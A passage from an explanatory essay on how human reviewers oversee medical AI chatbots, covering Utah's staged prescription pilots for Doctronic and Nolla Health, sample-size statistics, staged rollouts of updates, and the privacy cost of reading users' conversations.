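Scult and colleagues don't report how many conversations were flagged, how many the clinicians read, how large the random sample was or how often conversations in either group turned out to be poor. They also don't say whether clinicians knew the automatic score before they judged a conversation, which could have inflated the agreement. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, another advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. The two repairs are good evidence that reading samples can improve a chatbot. They don't establish whether the coach is safe, but the company could answer much of that question by publishing the missing figures.

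### Utah's staged pilots

Utah is testing how much evidence a service needs before it can move from prior approval to sampling. The state temporarily exempts companies from some of its rules so they can try out AI. One of these companies, Doctronic, has a chatbot that asks patients about their condition, side effects and other medicines, then decides whether to renew an existing prescription. It covers about 190 medicines, including lisinopril and ibuprofen.

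Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a doctor reviews the renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, and then 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The doctor approves the prescription rather than each chat message, so the conversation runs without delay.

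A newer pilot by Nolla Health goes further, because its AI issues first prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. Later, doctors review only a weekly sample. The AI can prescribe only pre-approved topical treatments, and only to adults whose acne isn't severe.

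The rule of three shows what each stage could establish if doctors found no faults in it, counting one case per patient:

| Cases without a fault | Upper limit on the fault rate with perfect reviewers | Upper limit if reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before issue) | 3% | 5% |
| 250 (Doctronic, before issue) | 1.2% | 2% |
| 500 (Nolla, after issue) | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 (Doctronic, after issue) | 0.3% | 0.5% |

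A hundred cases is a very small sample. An AI that got one prescription in 50 wrong would have a 13% chance of making no errors in it, and if the doctors caught only 60% of its mistakes, there would be a 30% chance that they found none. A 2% error rate may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, for which even 1% would be alarming.

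Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

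The second figure could not have been lower than the first, because second doctors looked only at cases in which the first had objected. If they had also examined the approved cases and objected to 9% of them, only 83% of all cases would have had two approvals. Slides from the State of Utah present the results more favourably, noting that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. That is reassuring about ordinary cases, but two doctors who agree on nearly everything can still both miss a rare dangerous interaction. The American College of Physicians similarly objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

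In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying the pilot was already safe because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They also promised that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next stage. Using prior approval this way is better than treating it as permanent protection, because it lasts for a limited time and produces evidence about whether to continue. The state has begun an independent evaluation, but the evidence would be stronger if it also planted errors to see which ones the doctors miss.

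The final stage may cover very few renewals. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites figures that Doctronic gave the state, in which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. That is at most 67 a month, so a 5 to 10% sample would contain three to seven. Even at seven a month, doctors would need three and a half years to read 300 and bring the upper limit down to 1%. While the service is small, a fixed minimum, such as 100 a month, would be much more useful than a percentage.

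Reviews of earlier cases also become less relevant when the software changes. Doctronic's doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. After such a change, the earlier cases come from a stricter system than the one patients are using, so the count should start again, at least for the kinds of request the AI used to refuse. Similarly, a single defect brings back full inspection under Dodge's plan. Doctronic's review schedule has no automatic return to prior approval, although the state can modify or cancel the pilot.

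### The users who come first

On the example service, reviewers would almost certainly find a faulty reply on the first day, but 500 people would already have received one. The sample would include only about five of those replies.

An operator can help some of the others by treating a serious fault like a product recall. If the pharmacist finds the ibuprofen reply the next morning, she can send the man a correction, which may still be useful because he probably plans to take the tablets for several days. The operator can then search its records for everyone who mentioned lisinopril or a similar drug and received the same advice. This works only if the service keeps its conversations and can contact its users, and it doesn't help anyone who has already been harmed.

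Faults also arrive in bursts, often after a change to the model or its instructions. Suppose an update raises the example service's fault rate from 0.5% to 5%. If everyone gets the update at once, up to 5,000 people a day could receive a faulty reply before the reviewers finish their next sample. The operator can instead release it to a small share of users, have reviewers read the first 100 replies immediately, and withdraw it if they find two or more faults. With reviewers detecting 60% of faults, the operator would withdraw the update about 80% of the time if the fault rate had risen to 5%, and only 4% of the time if it hadn't changed.

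No affordable sample can guard against very rare, severe harm. If the chatbot gives potentially fatal advice once in a million replies, it does so about every ten days. A 1% sample would include such a reply once in 1,000 days on average, and reviewers who catch 60% would find one about every four and a half years. The operator has to prevent these replies in other ways, such as using a drug database to block lethal doses, or learn about them from complaints and doctors' reports. A long series of clean samples is not good evidence that the chatbot never gives such advice.

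### Reading private conversations

People tell health chatbots about illnesses, pregnancies and drug use that they may have kept from their families. A reviewer who reads 100 whole conversations a day reads 36,500 a year, and nearly all of them contain nothing to correct. Reviewing a sample therefore mostly benefits people other than the users whose conversations are read. Full review before delivery would be much more intrusive, since staff would read all 3.65 million conversations a year, but each user would at least have their own replies checked.

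At Grow Therapy, only designated quality staff and the client's own clinician can read the chats. The clinician's access improves safety, but a client who knows that his therapist can read the chat may leave out a relapse or a complaint about the therapy. In Utah, Doctronic must tell patients before they begin how it will use and share their data. Its monthly reports to the state include redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases, and public-records law may apply to some of what the state holds. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from selling user data and requires it to remove identities from individual records it shares for outside validation.

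Asking permission is fairer, but it can distort the sample. If people with HIV or a history of addiction refuse more often than others, reviewers will see too few of their conversations, and the operator will know least about the advice they receive. Removing personal details can also make the advice harder to judge. A name is easy to delete without affecting the review, but an age, a rare diagnosis and a list of medicines can identify someone in a small town, and a pharmacist needs those details to assess the advice.
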